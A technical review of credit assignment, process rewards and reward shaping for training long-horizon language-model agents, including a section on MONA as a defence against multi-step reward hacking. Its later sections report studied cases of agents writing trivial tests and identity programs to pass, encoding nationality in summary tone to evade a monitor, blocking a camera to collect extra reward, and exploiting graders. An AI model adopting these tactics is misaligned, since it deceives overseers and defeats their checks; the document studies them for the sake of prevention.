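GRPO, PPO (another widely used algorithm) and their relatives adjust the weights θ after each attempt in roughly this way:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(g_k \mid s_k)$$

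Here π_θ(g_k | s_k) is the probability that the model gives to segment g_k in state s_k, and the gradient is the change in weights that raises this probability fastest. A_k is the segment's credit. Positive credit makes the segment more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely. The two credit rules are:

$$\text{own reward: } A_k = R_k - b(s_k) \qquad\qquad \text{all later rewards: } A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K-1} R_j - b(s_k)$$

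The baseline b(s_k) is usually the average result from that state. It reduces noise without changing which segment the training favours.

Take the patch-or-test choice again, with the later reward now spread over two more segments:

| Opening | Rewards for the three segments | Credit for the opening, own reward | Credit for the opening, all later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
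| Write a test | 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Suppose the agent tries both openings equally often, and the average credit is subtracted from each. The own-reward rule then gives the patch +0.25 and the test −0.25, so the agent learns to patch. If the credit includes all later rewards, the same segment rewards give the patch −0.15 and the test +0.15, so the agent learns to write the test.

In its basic form, GRPO gives every segment the total reward for the attempt, including rewards from before the segment began. The segment can't affect those earlier rewards, so they add noise but don't favour any choice.

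The main drawback of counting later rewards is noise, because an early segment's credit then includes the luck of every segment after it. If the rewards of 100 segments vary independently and equally, the standard deviation of their sum is ten times that of one reward, so measuring the same difference between two openings takes about 100 times as many attempts. The credit also depends on the agent's current ability. If the agent writes the test but earns only 0.5 afterwards, the total is 0.8, and training favours the patch until the agent gets better at the later work.

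### Using a critic to carry credit back

PPO reduces this noise with a critic, a second model that estimates the value V of each state under the current policy. Without a discount, the credit is:

$$\delta_k = R_k + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k), \qquad A_k = \delta_k + \lambda A_{k+1}$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later values of δ get in a turn's credit. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and nothing before that, and the critic's estimates at the start of its three turns are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent succeeds, the three values of δ are −0.1, +0.4 and +0.3. With λ = 0, the first turn gets a credit of −0.1, because the critic's estimate fell. With λ = 1, it gets +0.6, the final reward minus the initial estimate. With λ = 0.8, it gets +0.41.

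At λ = 0, the critic estimates the value of everything after a single segment, so training accounts for long-term effects correctly only if the critic is accurate. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the critic is only a baseline, so its errors can't change which segment training favours.

*AgentPRM*, whose scores combine the chance of success with progress, uses the same calculation to train its PRM. The PRM learns partly from its own estimates for later steps, instead of relying on many continuations run from each step. This pushes each score towards the average of the scores that can follow it. In the work of Rohatgi and colleagues, this kind of self-consistency kept errors from accumulating. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on three agent tasks, the method needed less than an eighth of the computation of the methods it was compared with. That gain came from using the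 scores to choose among samples at run time, although the paper also applies them in reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that cancel over a trajectory

A designer can reward progress without changing the goal. Let Φ(s) be any measure of progress, called a potential, and add to each segment's reward the change in Φ from its start to its end. Over a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$$

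If Φ is zero once the task is over, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum is the same for every attempt at the task, so adding the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, even if Φ is a poor measure. With a discount factor γ, each added reward is γΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k), and their discounted sum is again −Φ(s₀).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. For a known task, more changes to the reward keep the same optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that do.

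In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. If the reward had been a change in potential, riding away from the goal would have subtracted as much reward as riding towards it added, and the total for every loop would have been zero. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures to rewards that lack this property.

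The potential's effect depends on the credit rule. Under GRPO's whole-attempt credit, shaping of this kind has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every attempt. If a segment's credit includes all later rewards, the potential contributes −Φ(s_k), which is only a baseline. Similarly, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for algorithms that learn a value for each action, adding the shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting those values at the potential. Experience can therefore correct a poor potential in these algorithms, as it can correct poor initial values.

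If each segment gets credit only for its own reward and its own change in Φ, nothing corrects errors in Φ. Training favours the segment with the highest R_k + Φ(s_{k+1}), so Φ acts as an end value. Its errors carry over to the policy, and each choice can lose up to 2ε, as in planning.

In the patch-or-test example, where the outcome is the final total, the choice of Φ determines which action gets more own-change credit. If Φ is the points earned so far, the patch raises it by 0.8 and the test by 0.3, so the patch gets more credit. If Φ is the best total still within reach, which starts at 1.2, the patch lowers it to 0.9 and the test leaves it unchanged, so the test gets more credit. These last two changes, −0.3 and 0, are the terms of the loss identity with the sign reversed.

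### Progressive point matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) builds a progress measure from one worked solution per problem.

1. A language model breaks the solution into "reasoning points", such as intermediate results, and notes which points depend on which.
2. The agent makes an attempt, which the method splits into turns or, if there are none, into equal chunks.
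3. After each chunk, a judge model counts how many points the attempt has reached so far.
4. The chunk's reward is the increase in that count.

For example, one problem asks how many adult animals live in a forest. Its solution has four points: there are 4 eagles in a neighbouring area, there are 4 + 4 = 8 in the forest, the forest's total is 8, and the final answer is 8. If an attempt has reached a running total of 1, 3, 3 and 4 points after its four chunks, each chunk's reward is the number of new points it reached, giving 1, 2, 0 and 1.

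An attempt that reaches a point also gets credit for everything that leads only to that point. An attempt that finds the right answer by another route therefore earns all four points, while a wrong answer earns at most three. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy always succeeds, the policies that maximise the total are the same as those that maximise success.

That condition matters because, unlike in standard shaping, a failed attempt keeps its points. Suppose one method always reaches eight points out of ten but never the answer, while another reaches all ten points and the answer half the time and only two points otherwise. The first averages 8 points and the second 6, so rewarding points alone favours the method that never succeeds. Adding an outcome reward can fix this. If ten points are worth 1 in total and a correct answer adds another 1, the first method averages 0.8 and the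 second 1.1.

In most of their experiments, Fu and colleagues add the outcome reward to the reward of every chunk. Apart from this reward, a chunk gets credit only for its own gain. The proof concerns the total over an attempt, so it doesn't cover this credit rule. A chunk that prepares later work without reaching a listed point gets no progress credit.

This matters little in their tasks because progress is never lost. A model that takes a wrong turn in a proof can go back to an earlier result, but an agent that deletes a file or uses up its token budget can lose progress.

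Segment rewards give a clearer training signal. If the agent reaches each of n points with probability p once it has reached the points before it, the signal-to-noise ratio of outcome-only training is proportional to pⁿᐟ². With p = 0.8, going from 8 points to 24 reduces the chance of success from 17% to 0.5%, and an equally clear update takes about 36 times as many attempts. With segment rewards, the ratio stays constant as n grows if each point depends on the one before, and grows in proportion to √n if the points are independent.

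Fu and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM-Infinite, a generator of word problems. Solving each problem requires a chain of n calculations.

| Training reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Outcome and correctness of each chunk | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Outcome and points, whole-attempt credit | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
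| Outcome and points, credit for each chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

*Success rates after 400 million training tokens.*

Chunk-level credit helped most on the longest problems, as the theory predicts. But without the outcome reward, success at n = 24 fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, little better than no training. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from the outcome reward to finish within its token limit and format its answer correctly. The drop could also come from losing the credit that the outcome reward gives early chunks for later success, which those chunks' own gains don't include. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Dividing the credit by its standard deviation within each group of attempts, a usual step in GRPO, lowered success nearly as much, to 7.1%.

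### Dividing an outcome among subtasks

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HISR*, need no worked solution for the rewards themselves. They use GPT-4o to group an agent's turns into subtasks, then train a model to score each subtask so that the scores add up to the outcome:

$$\text{training loss} = \Big(R - \sum_{i} r_i\Big)^2$$

Dividing an outcome into segment scores that add up to it doesn't change the goal if each segment is credited with its own score and all later scores, without a discount. That credit equals the outcome minus the scores of earlier segments, which the current choice can't affect.

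The loss doesn't determine how to divide the outcome, though. For a success with two subtasks, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 fit as well as 0 and 1. In ALFWorld, the household simulator, the model gave about two-thirds of the reward to late segments.

To correct this, Lu and colleagues train a second model to predict each action from what happened before and after it. An action counts as important if this hindsight model gives it a higher probability than the agent's policy did. In one task, the agent takes a bowl from a fridge, washes it and puts it back. The raw scores for these subtasks are 0.118, 0.132 and 0.681. Weighting by importance and rescaling changes them to 0.205, 0.167 and 0.589.

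The rescaling gives every attempt's scores the same overall size. If applied literally, it would raise a failed attempt's small positive scores to the level of a success, and the scores would no longer add up to the outcome, as the safeguard requires.

PPO then trains the agent on these rewards, plus a small reward for actions that the environment can execute. Its critic and λ carry later rewards back to earlier turns, so each turn is trained on more than its own subtask's score.

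| Method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert trajectories | 73.1 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| PPO, outcome only | 73.9 | 51.0 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 73.4 | 51.2 | 61.8 |
| HISR | 83.6 | 59.1 | 69.1 |
| HISR without hindsight weights | 80.6 | 55.1 | 63.7 |
| HISR without subtask segments | 82.1 | 57.9 | 69.1 |
| HISR without either | 78.4 | 53.4 | 63.7 |

*VirtualHome is another household simulator.*

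The full method clearly beats outcome-only training, but the segments account for little of the gain. On ALFWorld's usual 134 tasks, scoring subtasks instead of single turns adds two successes, and the hindsight weights add four. GPT-4o classified 89.3% of the WebShop trajectories as needing no grouping of turns, so Lu and colleagues scored single turns there.

### Better credit from a single final reward

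Much of the benefit of segment rewards is available without them. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) give one reward at the end of the task and change only how they assign credit for it to the agent's earlier actions.

Researchers have observed that a critic's estimates change mostly between turns rather than within them. In one search agent's training, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within a trajectory. Ordinary PPO applies the decay factor λ once per token, so with λ = 0.95, a prediction error 100 tokens later keeps 0.6% of its weight. The credit an earlier turn receives therefore depends almost entirely on the critic. Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO) applies λ once per turn instead, and with λ = 0.8, an error ten turns later keeps 11% of its weight.

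MPO then raises the credit for some tokens within a turn and lowers it for others, keeping the turn's average credit fixed. It also limits updates based on how much they change the probability of the whole turn.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.8% | 24.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 33.9% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% | 11.7% |
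| MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% | 13.3% |

*Success on a single attempt, for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The first three benchmarks test search agents.*

MPO beat the best competing method on each of the three search benchmarks, by 4.3, 3.9 and 0.7 percentage points. Every method in the table trained on the outcome alone, so this lead comes from how MPO assigns credit. The adjustment within turns mattered most. Without it, success on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 41.8%.

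Ren and colleagues also varied λ. Success on BrowseComp-Plus was 47.5% at 0.6, 48.1% at 0.8 and 46.4% at 0.85. Each value had only one training run, so these differences may be due to chance. They didn't test λ = 0 or λ = 1, which would have compared relying on the critic with giving credit for the whole remaining trajectory.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use no critic. After a successful attempt, they show the model the final state and measure the probability it then assigns to each action it took. Actions with a higher probability than the attempt's average get more of the credit. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method had a success rate of 91.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% in WebShop, compared with 66.1%.

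*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gives a reason to expect that training of this kind also teaches a model about individual steps. Its Progress Advantage is a score for an action a in state s, computed from a trained policy π\* and the reference model π_ref that training started from:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. An action's score is 1.39β if training raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and −0.69β if training halved its probability. For a policy that is optimal under this penalty, the score equals the action's value minus the state's overall value, even when the environment's replies are random.

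The paper uses the score only to judge finished attempts, so it offers no comparison with outcome-only training. Using the score to choose among eight attempts, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.1% success over four agent benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for a random choice. On AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks, choosing by score did worse (91.8%) than a single attempt in which the model always took its most likely token (94.8%).

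How well the score works also depends on the reference model. In the puzzle Sokoban, where the researchers had trained the policy themselves and knew its starting point, the score picked out a successful attempt for all 64 puzzles. With a related model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points.

### Agents that collect rewards for activity

Dense rewards can also teach an agent to do more of whatever earns them. *Seg-ReSearch* (2026) documents a clear case in image segmentation. The agent must search the web to find out what an object looks like, such as a newly released car, and then outline that object in a video.

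When every valid search earned a fixed bonus, the agent quickly learned to search needlessly. Its outlines scored 41.1 for accuracy, compared with 41.3 without a process reward.

Myopia doesn't explain this failure. The training algorithm was GRPO, so each search received credit for the whole attempt. An agent with perfect foresight would have searched just as often, because each extra search increased the total reward.

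The remedy in *Seg-ReSearch* is a bonus that grows by less with each valid action. An attempt with k valid actions receives 1 − 0.3ᵏ, up to a cap of ten actions, so the bonus is 0.7 for one action, 0.91 for two and 0.973 for three. The agent settled at about 2.5 searches. Accuracy rose to 44.8, and to 46.0 with a further reward for a sensible first search.

Both bonuses depend only on how many valid actions the agent has taken, so each is a change in a potential and telescopes. They differ from Ng and colleagues' shaping because the potential isn't zero at the end. The final potential stays below 1 with the tapering bonus but grows with every search with the fixed bonus, so telescoping alone doesn't prevent reward hacking.

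### When outcome rewards are enough

Outcome-only training is hard to beat when the agent already succeeds fairly often. On the shortest GSM-Infinite problems, it did better than point matching with chunk-level credit (68.4% against 65.2%). A poorly chosen process reward can also be worse than none. Adding a reward based on a judge's verdict on whether each chunk was correct lowered success at every problem length, and more than halved it on the shortest problems.

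Fu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on real competition problems. On the AIME 2025 competition, the model scored 56.0% with outcome-only training and 53.5% with point matching. On another competition, HMMT 2025, it scored 35.4% with outcome-only training and 37.9% with point matching. Neither gap is large enough to favour one method.

In Lu and colleagues' ALFWorld comparison, an earlier method with turn-level process rewards scored 73.9, the same as outcome-only PPO. Two others scored 75.4, a difference of about two tasks.

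Outcome-only training fails most clearly when success is very rare. GRPO's training signal comes from differences between attempts at the same problem, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no signal. The untrained model's average success rate on the shortest problems is 13.4%. At that rate, all the attempts in a group of 16 fail about 10% of the time, compared with 94% of the time at a success rate of 0.4%.

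Fu and colleagues tested the second case on 382 hard mathematics problems. GRPO left the success rate at 0.4%, while point matching raised it to 3.5%. Unlike GRPO, point matching used worked solutions in training, but a method that gave the model the opening of each solution as a hint reached only 1.2%.

However, rare success doesn't explain every failure. On the GSM-Infinite problems with 16 and 24 calculations, outcome-only training barely improved the model, even though the untrained model succeeded 5.6% of the time. If that rate were the same for every problem, about 60% of groups would contain a success. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, which an outcome reward credits as much as sound reasoning.

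## Short-sighted training as a guard against reward hacking

Crediting each step with all later rewards corrects myopia, but this helps only if those rewards measure what the developers want. If an agent can earn a high reward later by cheating, the same credit reinforces the earlier steps that made the cheating possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high total reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. An overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step.

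Their remedy is to make training short-sighted on purpose. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which they developed at Google DeepMind, trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the step's own reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI model, but must give the estimate without checking what the step leads to. Later rewards are not credited to the step. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans if each step looks useful to the overseer.

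In control terms, the planning horizon is N = 1 and approval is the end value, so the earlier results on end values apply. Exact approval gives an optimal policy, and approval based on an expert's value function gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. With a one-step horizon, though, the agent depends heavily on the accuracy of the approval.

### Easy tests and coded summaries

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the final reward counted towards the first step.

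In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, solved short Python problems. It wrote ten tests and then a program, and was rewarded for the share of those tests the program passed. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary training gave higher scores than MONA on the agent's own tests and lower scores on a separate set of good tests.

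The test score carried a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the easy tests receive a total reward of 1.1 and the thorough ones 0.7. Under MONA, both receive 0.1, which removes the incentive to write easy tests without giving the agent a reason to avoid them.

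Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, put this objection to Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being told to, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The result may therefore depend on the scorer's existing tendencies or the agent's initial habits. The researchers also told the agent to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, so it may have partly been recovering skills it already had.

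In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

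The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned about her thin margin. Changing nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but made no difference to the MONA agent's, which was about 0.4.

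The penalty didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid on which an agent pushes two boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can get both boxes into the hole by first blocking the camera with one of them.

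The researchers used the value function of a policy that always pushes in a single box as the approval signal. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the researchers' released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward 91.5% of the time, and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

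Here approval removes the incentive to cheat and also penalizes cheating. Blocking the camera uses up moves without bringing the single-box policy closer to its goal, so it scores worse than heading for the hole. When Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always cheated, MONA replaced the cheating with the intended behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the hack.

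The researchers also varied the planning horizon from one step to the full 50. The agent cheated once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack. This safe range extended to longer horizons when blocking the camera took more boxes.

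For horizons above one, the experiments differ slightly from the method the paper proposes. The proposed method adds up the rewards of several steps and then adds approval once, at the end. The experiments added approval at every step, which counted the same future progress several times.

In a fourth environment, there was no hack to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but went back to competing under both methods.

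### Why the end value's source matters

The coding task shows what an agent gains and loses when approval replaces an end value learned from results. Suppose the agent can write three kinds of tests, and all three earn the same immediate reward. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tests | Later measured reward | Overseer's forecast | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
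| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unusual but better | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An end value learned from outcomes approaches the numbers in the first column, so the agent writes easy tests. A more accurate critic only makes this choice more certain. If the overseer's approval is used instead, the agent follows the second column and writes thorough tests. This avoids the hack, but the agent also doesn't write the unusual tests, because the overseer doesn't see why they would help.

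Approval is a poor end value when judged by the measured reward. Its error is 0.8 for the easy tests, but that error protects against the hack. The error of 0.4 for the unusual tests is a drawback, because an overseer who can't foresee the reward from a hack may also fail to foresee the reward from a brilliant idea.

### When results leak into approval

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan environment, they had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

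This form of approval is a rollout, which control theory recommends as an end value. The single-box policy's value function is also a rollout, but it was safe because that policy never pushes in a second box, however well the agent has prepared for it. Here the frozen model finishes the task, and a summary's tone could influence it.

Many process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, learn from whether sample continuations succeed, so the ban on using outcomes excludes them. It still allows a model that predicts human judgements of each step. But step scores don't reliably prevent cheating on their own, since ordinary training led to cheating in both language-model environments even though the first step had a separate reward.

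Outcomes can also re-enter the reward through the overseer's forecasts. If the overseer used a prediction market to rate loan summaries, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. Filan describes the dangerous case as an overseer with middling insight, who foresees the high reward but not the bad way in which the agent will earn it. For example, an agent might set up a company to pursue a sensible-sounding target, and the overseer might approve the target without knowing what the company will do to reach it. An overseer who foresees neither won't reward the preparation, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. Lindner agreed that the middle case could happen and had no general solution, but expected it to be less common than the other two.

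### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding environment, agents sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers removed the incentive for this by penalising long programs. They argue that a hack confined to one step is easier to detect, because the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less time to reach an unfamiliar situation.

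Short-sighted training also leaves the agent with an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. If a step can tamper with the approval process, the overseer's rating may no longer reflect the step's quality. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes drawing two actions independently from the policy, carrying out one and asking for feedback on the other. An action that tampers with the feedback then doesn't raise its own rating. This addresses tampering, but the agent could still win approval for a bad action by describing it persuasively.

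Evidence from long coding tasks suggests that both short and long hacks matter. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that its measure of reward hacking grows with program size. Agents can pass the visible tests with a shortcut for each feature without building a design in which the features work together. Such a shortcut can fit inside one segment, so MONA would help only if the overseer foresaw the trouble it would cause.

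*SWE-Marathon* (2026) documents longer attempts at reward hacking. Agents tried to exploit the grading in 15 of 20 audited tasks, and several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. None earned reward, so training on them would not have reinforced them. But the attempts used only 5 to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same tasks, so an agent could learn to prefer an exploit that succeeded.

### Where one step should end

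A developer can define a step as a single click or as an hour of work. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the agent can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. On a research task, for example, an overseer might judge the agent's approach after an hour instead of the result after a day. In the comments below Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post, also titled *MONA*, Shah recommends grouping perhaps 100 actions into a step if each action is only a click. Shah would also let the overseer see the step's immediate result, to prevent simple mistakes.

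With longer steps, the agent relies on approval less often, so errors in approval have fewer chances to do harm. But a hack that would take five separately approved short steps may fit inside one longer step. More capable agents can do more in the same time, so their steps may have to be shorter, unless better oversight tools let people judge longer ones.

A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more capable, as the three-step patch-or-test example showed. A shorter horizon isn't always safer either, because a short-sighted agent can start a hack by accident if the first step looks useful.

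### How much ability the agent loses

The usual example of what MONA might lose is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan is less sure and suggests that a panel of strong players might have approved the move, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Lindner makes a similar argument about research, where recognising a good proposal is much easier than coming up with one.

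*Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* rejects MONA mainly because it makes agents less capable. It also warns that training meant to produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that this is possible. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later hack, but an agent could still have unintended goals and choose a step that commits it to them.

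The 2025 paper didn't recommend MONA for AI systems of the time, whose reward hacks people could usually detect and correct. Google DeepMind (2025) presents MONA as research towards keeping AI systems' long-term planning understandable to humans as the technology improves.

A practical version needs approval that is easy enough to give at every step, which probably means training a model to provide it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

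Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also needed examples of cheating to learn from. The experiment therefore does not show whether a learned overseer can guide an agent well without rewarding a hack that nobody has recognised.

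## Does the theory explain failures on long agent tasks?

Control theory would explain why agents fail on long tasks if four premises were all true:

1. Agents guided by process rewards fail more often as tasks get longer.
2. Their guidance covers a shorter horizon than the goal.
3. Their process rewards are poor end values.
4. Better end values or more lookahead remove the failures.

### Longer tasks are harder with or without process rewards

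The most direct evidence that failures grow with length comes from Wang and colleagues, whose agents searched a database of facts. As questions required more links, accuracy fell quickly with the single-step method and more slowly with lookahead.

However, agents do worse on longer tasks whatever guides them. Process rewards are to blame only if they make the decline steeper, and training experiments suggest the opposite. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a system that trains agents on the feedback that follows each action, reports that adding step scores to the outcome reward helps on long tasks. An earlier system, RLAnything, also beat outcome-only training for agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games and write code. Progressive point matching helped on longer word problems but not on the shortest ones.

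Whether step rewards help can depend on how they are assigned. *AttnSR* (2026) divides reward among an agent's steps based on which earlier steps the model attended to when it wrote its final response. The method improved results in ScienceWorld, the text game about experiments, at every checkpoint and cut the number of actions in the environment by 29.9%. In an ablation test, simply accumulating step rewards did not produce this benefit.

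### Whether the guidance is short-sighted depends on the method

An agent that ranks segments by their own rewards at run time is short-sighted by construction. In training, it depends on the credit rule, and some systems mix the two rules described earlier. In *OpenClaw-RL*, the reward for step t is

$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

where o is the outcome and the rᵢ are m separate judgements of that step by a PRM. The system compares this reward with those for the same-numbered step in other attempts. A step therefore gets credit for final success, but not for the scores of later steps.

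Suppose the symptom patch has a step score of 0.8 and leads to success half the time, while the test scores 0.3 and leads to success 90% of the time. Their average rewards are 1.3 and 1.2, so training favours the patch. If the patch led to success only 30% of the time, its average would fall to 1.1 and training would favour the test. The outcome term corrects the myopia only when the gap in success is larger than the gap in step scores.

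Many agents use no PRM. Wang and colleagues assume that a model reasoning step by step behaves as if it followed a local score, but the trained policy in ALFWorld did well without search, which is evidence against that assumption. The study of four-in-a-row is better evidence of myopia in ordinary reasoning, though it covers one game and older models.

### Process rewards predict poorly early in a task

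Most evidence on the quality of process rewards comes from mathematics, where PRM scores from earlier steps predict the final answer less well. For agents, the most direct evidence comes from the predictor for unfinished coding tasks, whose scores rose with length even though the outcomes were the same. In robotics, learned end values often work well but can fail outside their training conditions.

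According to Chen and colleagues' survey of long agent tasks, PRMs tend to be overconfident and, without an independent check, to reward steps that look plausible rather than correct ones. Human labels help, and one mathematics project collected 800,000 of them, but Chen and colleagues consider labeling on that scale unaffordable for each agent task.

A PRM can also predict outcomes badly and still rank the right action first. The missing experiment would find the best candidate at each decision an agent actually makes, then measure how much lower the chance of success is with the PRM's choice. This is feasible in ALFWorld, where Chen and Chen computed the best actions with an exact planner, but they had general language models rate the candidates, not a PRM.

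Chen and colleagues raise a further worry about such tests. Researchers use process scores to train agents and similar measures to evaluate them, so if both rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, the evaluation will miss part of the error. The survey presents this as a hypothesis and gives no example of it.

### Lookahead reduces failures but doesn't remove them

The experiment with forced first links shows that early choices can cause agents to fail, though it used a small, fully known environment. Adding lookahead improved results there, but it removed only one kind of failure. Wang and colleagues found that most of the failures remaining under FLARE, their planner, came from searching too little or stopping badly, such as going round in a loop or ending before the agent reached an answer.

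Evidence from other fields is mixed. In mathematics, tree search guided by a PRM did no better than choosing among finished answers. Robotics provides the cleanest comparisons. The simulated truck's end value eliminated collisions at a one-step horizon, but its benefit at longer horizons was uncertain.

Training for longer tasks can make an agent worse at short ones. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at several horizon settings, from 4K to 16K. On a task in the text editor Vim, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and the 16K agent in three of eight, though eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success. The 16K agent also took nearly twice as many steps per attempt. In its failed attempts at another task, writing a web scraper, the 16K agent often produced a working script,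 noticed a small formatting issue and then broke the script while trying to fix it. The same persistence helped on tasks that required recovering from errors.

### Agents that finish a week's work

If step-by-step agents couldn't plan, they should fail at long tasks with connected parts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates such tasks by the time a human expert needs and estimates the length at which an agent would succeed half the time.

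In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

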